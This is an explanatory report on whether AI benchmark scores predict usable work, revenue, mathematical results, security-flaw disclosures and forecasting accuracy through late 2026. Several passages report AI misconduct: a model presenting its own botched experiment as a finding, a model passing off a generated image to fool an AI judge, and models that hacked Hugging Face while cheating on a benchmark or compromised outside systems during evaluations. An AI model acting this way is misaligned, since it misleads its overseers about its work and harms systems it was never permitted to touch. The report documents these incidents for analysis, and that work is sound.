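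In a larger study, METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 AI-written patches, most of which had passed the benchmark's tests. They also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted years before, and approved only 68% of them. The maintainers didn't know who or what had written each patch. METR divided each model's approval rate by 0.68 to adjust for the rejected human patches, so a raw rate of 34% becomes 50%.

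Even after this correction, approval rates averaged 24 points below the benchmark scores (standard error 2.7). About half the patches that passed the tests would not have been accepted. Some didn't fix the bug or broke other code, while others worked but were badly written. The correction assumes that maintainers are as likely to reject a good AI patch as a good human one. Without the correction, the gap is 35 points.

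The effect on the trend is much less certain. Approval rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than benchmark scores, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR kept only models that had been the best at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, which is no evidence of a difference. The study clearly shows that scores on this benchmark overstate how often a patch is ready to use, and contamination also inflates them. But the study doesn't show that useful work is improving more slowly than the scores.

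METR doesn't treat the gap as a fixed limit on the models either. Each agent had one attempt, while a human contributor would normally read the reviewer's comments and try again. Better instructions might also fix many of the style problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025.

### Benchmarks made from paid work

Three newer benchmarks use work closer to what clients and employers pay for. GDPval, from OpenAI, covers 44 occupations in the nine industries that contribute most to US output. Experts compare the AI's work with a professional's, without knowing which is which. The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, uses old projects from the freelance site Upwork. APEX-Agents, from the company Mercor, covers banking, consulting and corporate law. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, compared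 all three:

| | GDPval | APEX-Agents | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,320 | 480 | 240 |
| Origin | Written by experts | Written by experts | Real freelance projects |
| Average human time | 7 hours | 2 hours | 29 hours |
| Files supplied | Only relevant ones | Relevant and irrelevant | Only relevant ones |
| Grading | Experts compare with human work | AI checks a list of facts | Experts compare with human work |
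| Best score, February 2026 | 74% | 30% | 4% |

In one GDPval task, the model prepares a price quote for a buyer of medical equipment, using a spreadsheet of prices and looking up the relevant international standards. In a Remote Labor Index project, it receives photographs of a set of earbuds and has to produce a 3D model and five animations, work that took a freelancer 60 hours.

The 74% that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro scored on GDPval combines wins and ties. Experts preferred the model's work to the professional's 60% of the time, called 14% of the comparisons ties, and preferred the professional's 26% of the time. OpenAI has since made GDPval v2, an internal successor with longer projects. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, scored 6.2 points more on it than GPT-6 Astra. This gain can't be added to the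 74% because the tasks have changed.

The best score on the Remote Labor Index has risen from 2.5% at its launch to 15.8%, or from 6 projects to 38. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives these results for models it tested in mid-2026:

| Model | Projects at least as good as the professional's | Budget per project |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | $50 |
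| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | $50 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | $150 |

Some of the increase came from better test conditions. The first agents had an hour per project and little useful software. Newer agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications, and a second agent that criticised their work until it approved the result or the budget ran out. Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 worked under nearly the same conditions, so most of the difference between their scores probably comes from the models. Fable 5 did have a larger budget, because its tokens cost more.

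Even a 15.8% success rate may not save a client money. If Fable 5 spent its whole budget every time, each acceptable project would cost about $950, compared with the average of $600 that clients originally paid. The actual cost of running the model is lower because many projects finish under budget, but that doesn't include the cost of finding the one acceptable result in about six.

### Why one score is 74% and another 4%

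The grading rule explains little of the difference, because GDPval and the Remote Labor Index both count a tie with the professional as a success. Brand and Burnham point to the longer projects and to models' weakness with images, sound and video. Later results favour the explanation based on images, sound and video. The Center for AI Safety found that success on the Remote Labor Index didn't fall as the human time for a project rose. Models still couldn't transcribe music or try out a fast-moving game, tasks a skilled person does quickly, but they finished in minutes some digital art and programming projects that would take a person hours. These findings are a reason not to apply METR's time horizons, which come mostly from software tasks, to remote work in general.

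Many of the freelance projects also require the model to operate graphical software, a skill that is improving. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, compared with 65.7% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Scores on the Remote Labor Index may therefore rise quickly for reasons that have little to do with the documents and spreadsheets in GDPval.

Scores on both benchmarks have risen along with general capability, but a model's ECI score is a poor guide to its benchmark results. Gemini 3 Pro set an ECI record of 153 in November 2025 but completed only 1.25% of the freelance projects, fewer than the older Grok 4. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro are less than a point apart on the ECI, yet Fable 5 completed two and a half times as many projects as the standard version of GPT-5.5.

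Progress is also hard to see at low scores, as on the lower part of any S-shaped curve. Going from 2.5% to 15.8% adds 2 units of log-odds. Another gain of that size would raise the score to about 58% and look like a sudden breakthrough.

In all three benchmarks, the model receives one set of instructions and submits one result, with no chance to ask what the client meant. Brand and Burnham therefore expect high-scoring models to change how people work before replacing whole jobs, with people spending more time planning, delegating and checking.

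### A lag or a lasting divide

The gap between test scores and usable work may be a time lag. METR saw Claude 3.7 Sonnet make partial progress on documentation and code quality, and models could be improving at these as fast as at core programming tasks, but from a lower starting point. If so, human-graded work should improve with each generation of models, and failures should become less serious before they disappear.

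Alternatively, the divide between tasks that are easy to verify and tasks that aren't could last, because RL works best where a computer can supply the rewards. If RL drives progress, scores on checkable tasks should keep climbing while open-ended work improves slowly.

Several results from 2026 suggest that gains in useful work lag behind gains in benchmark scores. In METR's study, maintainers approved hardly more patches from Claude Opus 4 than from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many patches that would once have failed the tests now failed only on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mostly on quality. The sixfold rise on the Remote Labor Index is harder still to reconcile with a strict divide between work that a program can grade and work that it can't, because no simple program can grade an advertisement or a ring design. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues,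 2026) used over 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers, covering more than 6,000 text-based work tasks, and found broad, continuous improvement with little sign of abrupt jumps in narrow areas.

But a task can be hard to grade by computer and still have a clear goal, as most freelance projects do. The evidence for a divide is stronger where the goal is unclear. Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, including graphic design, short research reports and planning experiments. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that each model had a workspace, a Google account and about as much context as a new employee, and got one attempt without help. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average.

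The models did better at coding and data analysis than at work that needed judgment. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented those failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. METR's November update found a similar difference between coding and judgment. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested newer models, and again none met the standard for employees, including the two that lead the ECI. The two rounds of tests were only about a month apart, which is too short a time to tell whether the gap between benchmark scores and real work is temporary or lasting.

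Users' impressions of the newest models differ by developer. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thezvi finds that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems and is very good at pleasing AI graders, but struggles to work out what the user wanted. One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* describes Claude Fable 5.2 turning a small keyboard into a game console with six playable games from a single vague request. The article still finds important gaps, but says they are no longer simple errors. These are impressions from a few people, but they suggest that skill with vague requests depends on how a developer trains its models.

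Developers could narrow the gap by using AI judges to supply the missing rewards, if the judges were good enough. The Center for AI Safety built one for the Remote Labor Index and tuned it to match people's verdicts on older models. It was far too lenient on newer models, accepting 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects when people accepted 6.3%, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's when people accepted 8.3%. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order, but training rewards individual pieces of work, and a model can learn to exploit a judge's mistakes. For example, GPT-5.5 submitted a crude 3D model of a bathroom with an attractive picture that was supposed to show the model but came from an image generator. A judge has to open the 3D file to notice, and current agents are still weak at using 3D software.

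The evidence so far favours a lag for work with a clear brief, even when only people can judge the result. For open-ended work, the question is unsettled. A lag can also look like a divide to an employer, because most work is useful only when nearly all of it is right. If a task has ten independent requirements, a model that meets each one 65% of the time meets all ten about 1% of the time, and a model that meets each one 95% of the time meets all ten about 60% of the time. Fable 5.1 can already make an acceptable basic chart at the first attempt in most cases, so Hong and colleagues dropped that task from the test, and Epoch AI now partly automates it. Dropping tasks as models master them also keeps the average score down, so a future score of 65% could considerably understate progress.

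## Whether benchmark trends run ahead of economic and scientific impact

A leading indicator changes before another measure does, with a lag steady enough to be useful for prediction. Building permits are a leading indicator of finished houses because builders need a permit first. If benchmark scores lead economic and scientific impact in the same way, effects should follow a rise in scores after a similar delay each time, and a bigger rise should bring a bigger effect.

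If benchmark scores rise before revenue does, that alone is weak evidence that revenue follows them. If a capability index rises 14 points a year and revenue triples every year, a two-month lag will fit the data exactly as well as a two-year lag, because both trends are straight lines when revenue is plotted on a log scale, and shifting a straight line sideways doesn't change its slope. The lag can be estimated only when the growth rate changes. If the index speeds up and revenue speeds up nine months later, nine months is a reasonable guess, and a second change can test it.

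Some kinds of impact require more people to act than others do. A proof is finished once a model has written it and somebody has checked it. Revenue depends on customers choosing to pay, and adoption depends on workers handing over tasks. Productivity, or output per hour of work, may not change until many firms have reorganised. Harm depends partly on what attackers do and how fast defenders respond.

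### Software and AI revenue

Much of the recent growth in AI revenue comes from software, where benchmark scores have also risen fastest. You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI’s most important number*, add together the annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, so that customers moving from one to the other don't look like growth:

| Period | Combined annualised revenue at the start | Growth per year |
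|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $2.1 billion | 3.1-fold |
| 2025 | $6.5 billion | 4.7-fold |
| 2026, to August | $30 billion | 7.5-fold |

By August 2026 the total was $105 billion. Revenue growth sped up after capability growth did, but the lag varied. The ECI began rising faster in April 2024, and revenue growth picked up in 2025, perhaps a year later. By METR's estimate, Anthropic's models began improving about twice as fast after October 2025. The company's revenue more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026. If these accelerations are connected, the second lag was only a few months.

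You and Bye suggest that revenue surges when a product passes a threshold of usefulness. GPT-3 was a niche product, and OpenAI's revenue was only about $28 million in 2022. ChatGPT and GPT-4 then raised revenue to $1 billion annualised in 2023, after which growth slowed to threefold. Coding agents may have passed a similar threshold with Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. The ECI would have been a poor guide to that moment, since Google's Gemini 3 Pro held the record score that month. Google may have gained too, but Todd notes that Gemini's revenue is hard to separate from the rest of the company's.

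Anthropic's revenue growth then slowed, with no matching slowdown in benchmark scores. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports revenue of $17 billion for July to September, up 47% on the previous quarter, when it had grown 144%. The increase was also smaller in dollars, at about $5.4 billion compared with $6.9 billion the quarter before. The ECI record rose from 162.5 at the start of September to 174 in November.

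Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) raises the possibility that demand for Anthropic's products is nearing saturation. Limited supply could also explain the slowdown in revenue growth. Todd had doubted in the spring that the growth could last, because there wasn't enough compute to serve it, and Anthropic spent the third quarter buying expensive capacity on short contracts. Price cuts explain little of the slowdown. Price cuts and contract discounts together took about $600 million off revenue growth, and without them the quarter's growth would have been about 52%.

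OpenAI's annualised revenue was $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below its internal outlook, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), a syndicated Wall Street Journal story. Sales had surged after GPT-6 came out in September. GPT-6.2 Astra then scored higher than GPT-6 Astra on OpenAI's tests of professional work, but sales did not surge again, and thezvi found that most user feedback was negative.

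The weak debut of GPT-6.2, which people familiar with the matter blame for much of the flat period, can't be the whole explanation, because the model came out on 17 November, when the two months were three-quarters over. Better models can also reduce revenue at first. IBTimes UK reports that OpenAI cut Astra's token prices by 20%, so customers would have to buy 25% more tokens to spend the same amount. On one benchmark of professional work, the new Astra beat the old one at less than a third of the cost. A customer with a fixed amount of work would therefore pay less. One company's flat sales also don't mean that the market has stalled, since some of its customers may have gone to Anthropic, whose fourth-quarter figures aren't out yet.

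Accounting differences can also create an apparent bend in a revenue trend. In September, several news outlets put OpenAI's annualised revenue at $70 billion. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, explains that this figure came from an attempt to match Anthropic's accounting method. When a customer pays $100 for an AI service through a cloud provider, Anthropic records the full $100 as revenue and lists the provider's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. The apparent drop from $70 billion in September to $50 billion in November therefore reflects a difference in accounting rather than a fall in revenue.

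Adoption data suggest that a small part of the workforce accounts for much of the revenue growth. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports that the number of customers who spent at least $100,000 with Anthropic over twelve months rose from about 950 to 11,900 in a year. Existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as before. A PwC survey cited in Business Standard's *AI is transforming tech, but its wider revolution is still delayed* found that 14% of workers used generative AI daily and only 6% used agents. Revenue can therefore grow very fast while most people's jobs hardly change.

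### Open problems in mathematics

In mathematics, high benchmark scores came before major research results. OpenAI's o4-mini scored about 27% on FrontierMath in April 2025, and Todd puts the best score at 94% by September 2026. AI began to help resolve major open problems between those dates. In May 2026, according to The Decoder, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. By July the AI model Fable had helped to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra. In November AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, a question about the limits of efficient computation that had been open since the late 1970s.

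The scores didn't show when models would solve open problems, though. A FrontierMath score is an average over problems that somebody has already solved. An open problem may be far harder than any of them, or it may only need an idea that nobody has tried. A model can also make a discovery even if it fails on nearly every attempt, provided experts or proof-checking software can identify the one that worked.

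OpenAI's pretraining loss looks like a better signal in hindsight. It began to fall much faster in February 2026, three months before the Erdős result. But OpenAI didn't publish those losses until November, so outsiders couldn't have used them before then. One case also isn't enough to show a consistent lag between the two.

Solved problems aren't the only measure of scientific impact. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), Terence Tao and 24 other Fields Medalists accept that AI can solve major problems but argue that solving them is only a proxy for understanding. Mathematicians have still adopted AI quickly. Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (2026) reports that about half of new mathematics papers disclosed AI contributions by late November.

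### Security flaws in software

Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit security flaws by itself. Intel 471, a security company, reports that on an exploit-writing test Claude Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times under similar conditions. Anthropic attributed the gain to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, with no training aimed at security.

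Disclosures of security flaws then climbed. Software companies and researchers publish newly found flaws in a public register as CVEs (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), most of them with a severity rating. Epoch AI (2026) counted the high- and critical-severity CVEs from 21 notable organisations, such as Microsoft, Google and Linux, and found about 1,550 in June and 2,500 in July. July's total was about five times the highest monthly figure before the Mythos announcement, which was about 490.

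The rise is smaller across everyone who reports to the register. Adding the high and critical columns in Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026) gives these totals for 2026:

| Month | High- and critical-severity CVEs |
|---|---|
| February | 1,905 |
| March | 2,926 |
| April | 2,561 |
| May | 3,247 |
| June | 4,125 |
| July | 5,421 |
| August | 7,045 |
| September | 7,748 |
| October | 8,492 |
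| November | 7,995 |

July's total was about 2.4 times the highest month before March 2026. One possible reason for the difference is that large organisations got early access to the strongest models. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected partners through Project Glasswing before releasing it more widely.

The increase also appears to have started before the announcement. The March figure was already high, and Poleg (2026), in *Critical and high severity cybersecurity vulnerabilities from major vendors*, sees a rise under way in February among twenty vendors. Mythos Preview may have contributed to the March figure, because people used it to find bugs before the announcement. Earlier AI systems were also finding flaws. In February, Anthropic used Opus 4.6 to identify 112 issues in Firefox, 14 of them high-severity, and the security firm Aisle said its system had found all 12 previously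 unknown flaws in a January update to OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library.

Better models may not explain all of the increase. Epoch AI points out that interest in looking for bugs also grew. Reporting practices changed too, as Linux began assigning its own CVEs in February 2024 and soon added thousands for old bug fixes. False alarms are a less likely explanation, since reviewers confirmed 1,587 (91%) of the 1,752 serious Mythos findings they had checked by May, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags* (2026).

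AI almost certainly caused a good part of the rise in serious disclosures, and the test results came before most of it, but they were a poor guide to its size. Successful exploits in the tests rose about 90-fold from one model to the next, while serious disclosures roughly quadrupled between February and November. The two figures measure different skills, and people also had to confirm and report each flaw before it entered the register.

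Disclosing a software vulnerability produces a benefit only when somebody fixes the flaw, though disclosure isn't itself a harm. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had disclosed 5,087 vulnerabilities in open-source projects and knew of patches for 629, about one in eight. A high count could therefore mean safer software or more known flaws for attackers to exploit, depending on how quickly maintainers fix them.

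Some direct evidence on harm comes from OpenAI, which reported in late July that GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model had hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data, while trying to cheat on a security benchmark. The attack combined at least three previously unknown flaws. Epoch AI says that expert assessments and security benchmarks had already suggested frontier models could do this. The scores were a useful warning, but they couldn't be used to predict when or where an attack would happen.

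### Productivity and growth

Economy-wide figures show no comparable change in trend. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour in nonfarm businesses had grown 2.1% in a year, a rate at the low end of its range over the past two years. The economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter. Axios reported that the government had revised growth upwards because of consumer spending and business investment, which AI infrastructure construction had boosted.

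Growth figures combine the benefits of AI with the spending to build it. A new data centre adds to investment as soon as a company builds it, whether or not anyone later does useful work with it. An AI boom could therefore raise growth before it raises productivity, or even if the investment turned out to be a mistake.

Productivity is a more relevant measure, but the expected effect is still small. If the 6% of workers who use agents became 20% more productive, total output per hour would rise by about 1.2%, or 0.6 percentage points a year over two years. Hiring, recessions and shifts between industries can easily hide an effect of that size. Nobody can observe the same economy without AI, so productivity growth of 2.1% is compatible with a real contribution from AI or with none. It is evidence against the idea that AI has already transformed output across the economy as its benchmark scores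 have risen quickly.

### What sets the pace

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect capabilities to keep improving quickly but think human and organisational change will limit how fast society changes. In medicine, for example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and safety risks. They think such bottlenecks can change, and want researchers to ask how testing could become faster. They also see a growing gap between tasks that are easy to verify and open-ended ones. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the papers frontier agents produced. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier argued that no capability threshold leads to sudden impacts, a claim they list in *At a glance*.

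The case that real-world impact is keeping pace with benchmarks is strongest inside AI companies. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports both rising benchmark scores and changes in the company's own work. By May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. In April Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold, work the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years. Anthropic believes that most research consists of scaling something up, finding what breaks and fixing it, so automating that work could speed up progress even if people still choose the direction.

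In one experiment, Anthropic had agents work on the safety problem of whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. In a week, two researchers had closed about 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best achievable result. The agents closed 97%, using about $18,000 of compute. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models. The experiment is evidence that AI can have a fast effect on well-defined research, which Kapoor and colleagues don't dispute. It is much weaker evidence about AI's effect on choosing good problems, and AI is unusually easy to adopt at an AI company.

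The vulnerability data support both positions. Discovery increased within months of a large gain in capability, as people who believe in thresholds would expect. But maintainers then had to understand and repair the code, and Anthropic says the bottleneck has shifted from finding flaws to patching them. Crossing a capability threshold seems to have quick effects when the model's output is nearly the whole result, as with a proof or a bug report. Kapoor and colleagues' view fits the evidence better when other people have to change what they do before anyone benefits.

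Revenue falls somewhere between these cases. You and Bye separate growth caused by better models from growth caused by diffusion, in which more people adopt existing AI. Revenue could keep surging as models improve if each new level of capability starts its own wave of adoption, but if people are mostly adopting AI in general, growth should slow as the market fills up, regardless of benchmark scores. One slower quarter at Anthropic and two flat months at OpenAI are too little evidence to tell which explanation is right.

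### Signals closer to the effects

Benchmark scores gave useful early warning in mathematics and security by showing what AI had become able to do. They predicted the timing and size of revenue growth poorly, and no visible change in national productivity has followed them yet. Measures of the work people delegate to AI should predict impact better, if chosen carefully.

The share of work that AI takes part in is already becoming a less useful measure of progress. Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) reports that Claude has a role in over 90% of Anthropic's AI research and development, which leaves little room for the figure to rise. Claude leads only 26% of the work, a share that could still change a great deal. An even better measure would be the hours of human work that people delegate and then accept without redoing. Anthropic tracks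 a related measure, the share of coding sessions in which Claude succeeds without corrections. On the most open-ended tasks, this share rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026, though another copy of Claude judged whether the sessions succeeded.

Customer spending is harder to fake, but it depends on prices as well as usage. If customers do twice as much work with a company's product at half the price, its revenue stays flat. Publishing usage and prices alongside revenue would distinguish this from a loss of customer interest.

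Spending on compute comes earlier still, because developers must buy capacity before they can sell it. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. The company has also committed to about $895 billion of future spending, most of it on compute and infrastructure. These figures reflect the demand Anthropic expects from customers, and it could be wrong.

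For security, the number of serious flaws that remain unpatched would be more informative than the number disclosed, especially alongside a count of real attacks that includes incidents during testing. Anthropic has reported that its models compromised outside companies' systems several times during evaluations, without finding or exploiting any complex flaws. A benchmark of difficult exploits could easily miss that kind of risk.

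## How well forecasts from benchmark trends have done

If benchmark and compute trends are informative, people should be able to make good predictions from them. Some forecasters extend the scores on a single benchmark, and others extend an index that combines many. Panels and surveys collect the judgement of experts, who often start from a trend line and adjust it. Compute-driven models use trends in spending, chips and methods to calculate when a developer could afford to train an AI system with a given ability.

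### Single benchmarks

In August 2021 the best model solved 6.9% of the problems in MATH, a benchmark of maths competition questions. That month Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, ran a contest to predict the best scores on MATH and three other benchmarks for June of each year from 2022 to 2025. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) reports that forecasters predicted 12.7% on MATH for June 2022, but the result was 50.3%. On MMLU they predicted 57.1%, and the result was about 68%. Both results were far out in the tails of the forecasters' probability distributions. The forecasters overestimated progress on only one benchmark, a test of how well image-recognition models cope with deliberately altered pictures.

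The MATH score came from Minerva, a model whose developers published the result on the day the question closed. The previous record was about 7%, so the forecasters would have looked slightly too optimistic if the question had closed a day earlier. But they hadn't expected a score above 50% until 2025, so the timing explains only part of the miss. Small prizes don't explain it either, because Steinhardt had paid about $2,500 for a separate forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a good track record, and Minerva's score was around the 75th percentile of the group's forecast for 2026.

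Some forecasts were more accurate in the second year. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) found that the June 2023 score on MATH, 69.6%, was at the 41st percentile of his own forecast, and the MMLU score was at the 66th. Forecasts on the public site Metaculus were about as accurate. The contest's forecasters again put MMLU far too low. Their median forecast was 72.5%, although Steinhardt estimated that combining two existing methods would already have given 74.2%.

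A larger survey asked 421 people to predict where AI would be at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* gives the results:

| Measure | At the time of the survey | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 2% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research (expert baseline = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld, computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
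| Cybench, hacking contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% (72% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The respondents forecast benchmark results well, but they were an unusual group. Half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Those who expected this to take longer were about as accurate, though.

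The forecasts were too high for only one benchmark, SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI doubted that flawed tasks had capped the scores, because it estimated that 5% to 10% of the tasks had errors. OpenAI's later audit suggests a maximum score of about 84%, so a forecast of 88% may have been too high because of flawed tasks rather than because it overestimated the models' abilities.

### Extending an index

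Ho and colleagues tested the index behind the ECI by fitting a straight line to the scores of frontier models up to the start of September 2024. The line slightly underestimated scores over the next year, probably because reasoning models arrived just after the cut-off. The researchers had picked that date as the hardest for their method, so the test gives a fair idea of the method's error when a trend changes, but not of its typical error.

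Later scores allow a second test. GPT-5 came out in August 2025 with a capability of 2.65 on the paper's scale, or 150 on the ECI. Suppose a forecaster starts there and predicts the record 15 months later, in November 2026. Ho and colleagues' slope for frontier models is 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), and one unit is about 24 ECI points, so the gain is 0.55 × 1.25 × 24, or about 16 points. The paper also has a formula for turning capability C into a 50% time horizon:

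horizon in minutes = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

These are the forecasts under different assumptions:

| Basis of the forecast | Forecast ECI | Implied time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| All frontier models | 166 (163–170) | 38 hours (24–66) |
| Only models before April 2024 | 160 | 15 hours |
| Only models since April 2024 | 171 | 72 hours |
| Slope since April 2024, doubling every two years | 176 | 161 hours |
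| Actual record, Claude Fable 5.2 | 174 | 125 hours |

Changing the starting date of the data moves the forecast by 11 points, and replacing the straight line fitted to recent data with an accelerating curve adds another 5. The rate of acceleration in that row is arbitrary, so the fact that its forecast came close to the actual score is not evidence for the curve. The actual score is above the error band of the main forecast. That band allows for uncertainty in the slope but assumes that the slope won't change. Single ECI scores are uncertain by about 3 points either way, which makes the miss less clear-cut.

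The main forecast predicted two-thirds of the gain on the ECI. When converted to hours, the same forecast was too low by a factor of more than three, so calling a forecast "slightly" wrong means little without naming the scale. The hours are only illustrative, because Ho and colleagues fitted the conversion formula to models with much shorter horizons.

### A forecast that lasted a month

On 14 January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a forecasting researcher who had come third in the 2025 survey, predicted AI's time horizon at the end of the year, meaning the length of software task it would complete half the time. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 and an 80th percentile of 40. The best model measured by then, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours. In February METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. In *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (Planned Obsolescence,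 2026), Cotra raised her guess for the end of the year to over 100 hours.

Much of the difference comes from the trend Cotra chose. Starting from five hours in November 2025, the time horizon would reach 19 hours by the end of 2026 if it doubled every 207 days, METR's long-run rate, and 64 hours if it doubled every 109 days, the rate METR had estimated for models since 2024. Cotra knew that growth might have sped up, but she adjusted her forecast only slightly towards the faster rate.

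The measurement that led Cotra to quadruple the forecast was noisy, but other evidence supported the increase. Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours at least once, and agents had built programs, such as a web browser, that would take a person weeks or months. Cotra also argued that very long projects may split into shorter pieces, so a model that can handle 80-hour tasks might make progress on much larger ones. METR's original suite can't properly test either forecast because both are beyond its range.

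### Todd's scoring of 18 months

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compares forecasts by several groups with what happened up to October 2026. The general public and superforecasters, who have strong records on questions such as geopolitics, underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic, and Todd suggests reading their "six months" as six to 18 months.

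Todd's largest miss was on FrontierMath. In August 2025 he predicted that the best score would be 32% at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, and he was more bullish than most. OpenAI's o4-mini had scored about 27% that April, so he expected a gain of only about five points in 20 months. OpenAI's *GPT-5.2 for science and math* reports that a model released in December 2025 scored 40.3%. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Claude Fable 5 had reached 87% by June 2026. By September the record was 94%.

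Some of the rise came from corrections to the test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* explains that a new version, released on 12 June 2026, addressed errors in 42% of the problems. If none of the faulty problems could be solved as written, a model that scored 40% on the old version solved about 70% of the sound problems. The corrections could then account for up to 30 of the 54 points gained between December and September. Todd's forecast was still much too low, since GPT-5.2 beat it a year early on the old version.

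Revenue also grew faster than most people expected. Superforecasters predicted that OpenAI and Anthropic would reach a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion by July. Even *AI 2027*, a scenario of unusually fast progress, had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

The biggest forecasting error was in mathematics. In December 2024, over 1,000 published AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a major open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. He had put the chance of this happening by the end of 2027 at 7%, because he expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas.

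Todd's ranking of the groups is plausible, but it rests on a small set of questions, and he was one of the forecasters he scored. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found no overall difference between superforecasters and domain experts on 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025. That tournament, held in 2022 with 169 participants, also covered climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, so the experts could have had an advantage on AI that doesn't show in the overall result. Steinhardt compared the two groups' forecasts for MATH and MMLU, and the AI experts did better.

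Todd made his formal forecasts for the Forecasting Research Institute's newer panel, LEAP, which surveys AI experts, superforecasters and the public over three years. Comments on *Introducing LEAP* record a correction to one published result. The question had asked people to predict what others would conclude rather than say what they themselves thought would happen.

### Forecasts that were too high

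Well-known individuals have often overestimated AI. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five of its 12 forecasts by August and counted four as misses, all of them too early. These predicted that radiologists would become obsolete, that AI would be writing 90% of code by 2025, that it would be smarter than any human by the end of that year, and that agents would join the workforce in 2025. The ledger picks the "loudest" predictions, so its 20% success rate is weak evidence about forecasters in general. Some of the misses may have been wrong only about timing, as Claude was writing over 80% of Anthropic's new code by May 2026.

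Todd's revenue forecast was probably too high. His median for the leading companies' combined revenue at the end of 2026 was $225 billion a year. OpenAI was at about $50 billion in late November, so the others would need $175 billion between them, and Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was equivalent to only $68 billion a year. Overall, events have moved more slowly than *AI 2027* predicted, at 70% to 90% of its pace by its creators' estimate. Respondents to the 2025 survey also overestimated public concern. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did.

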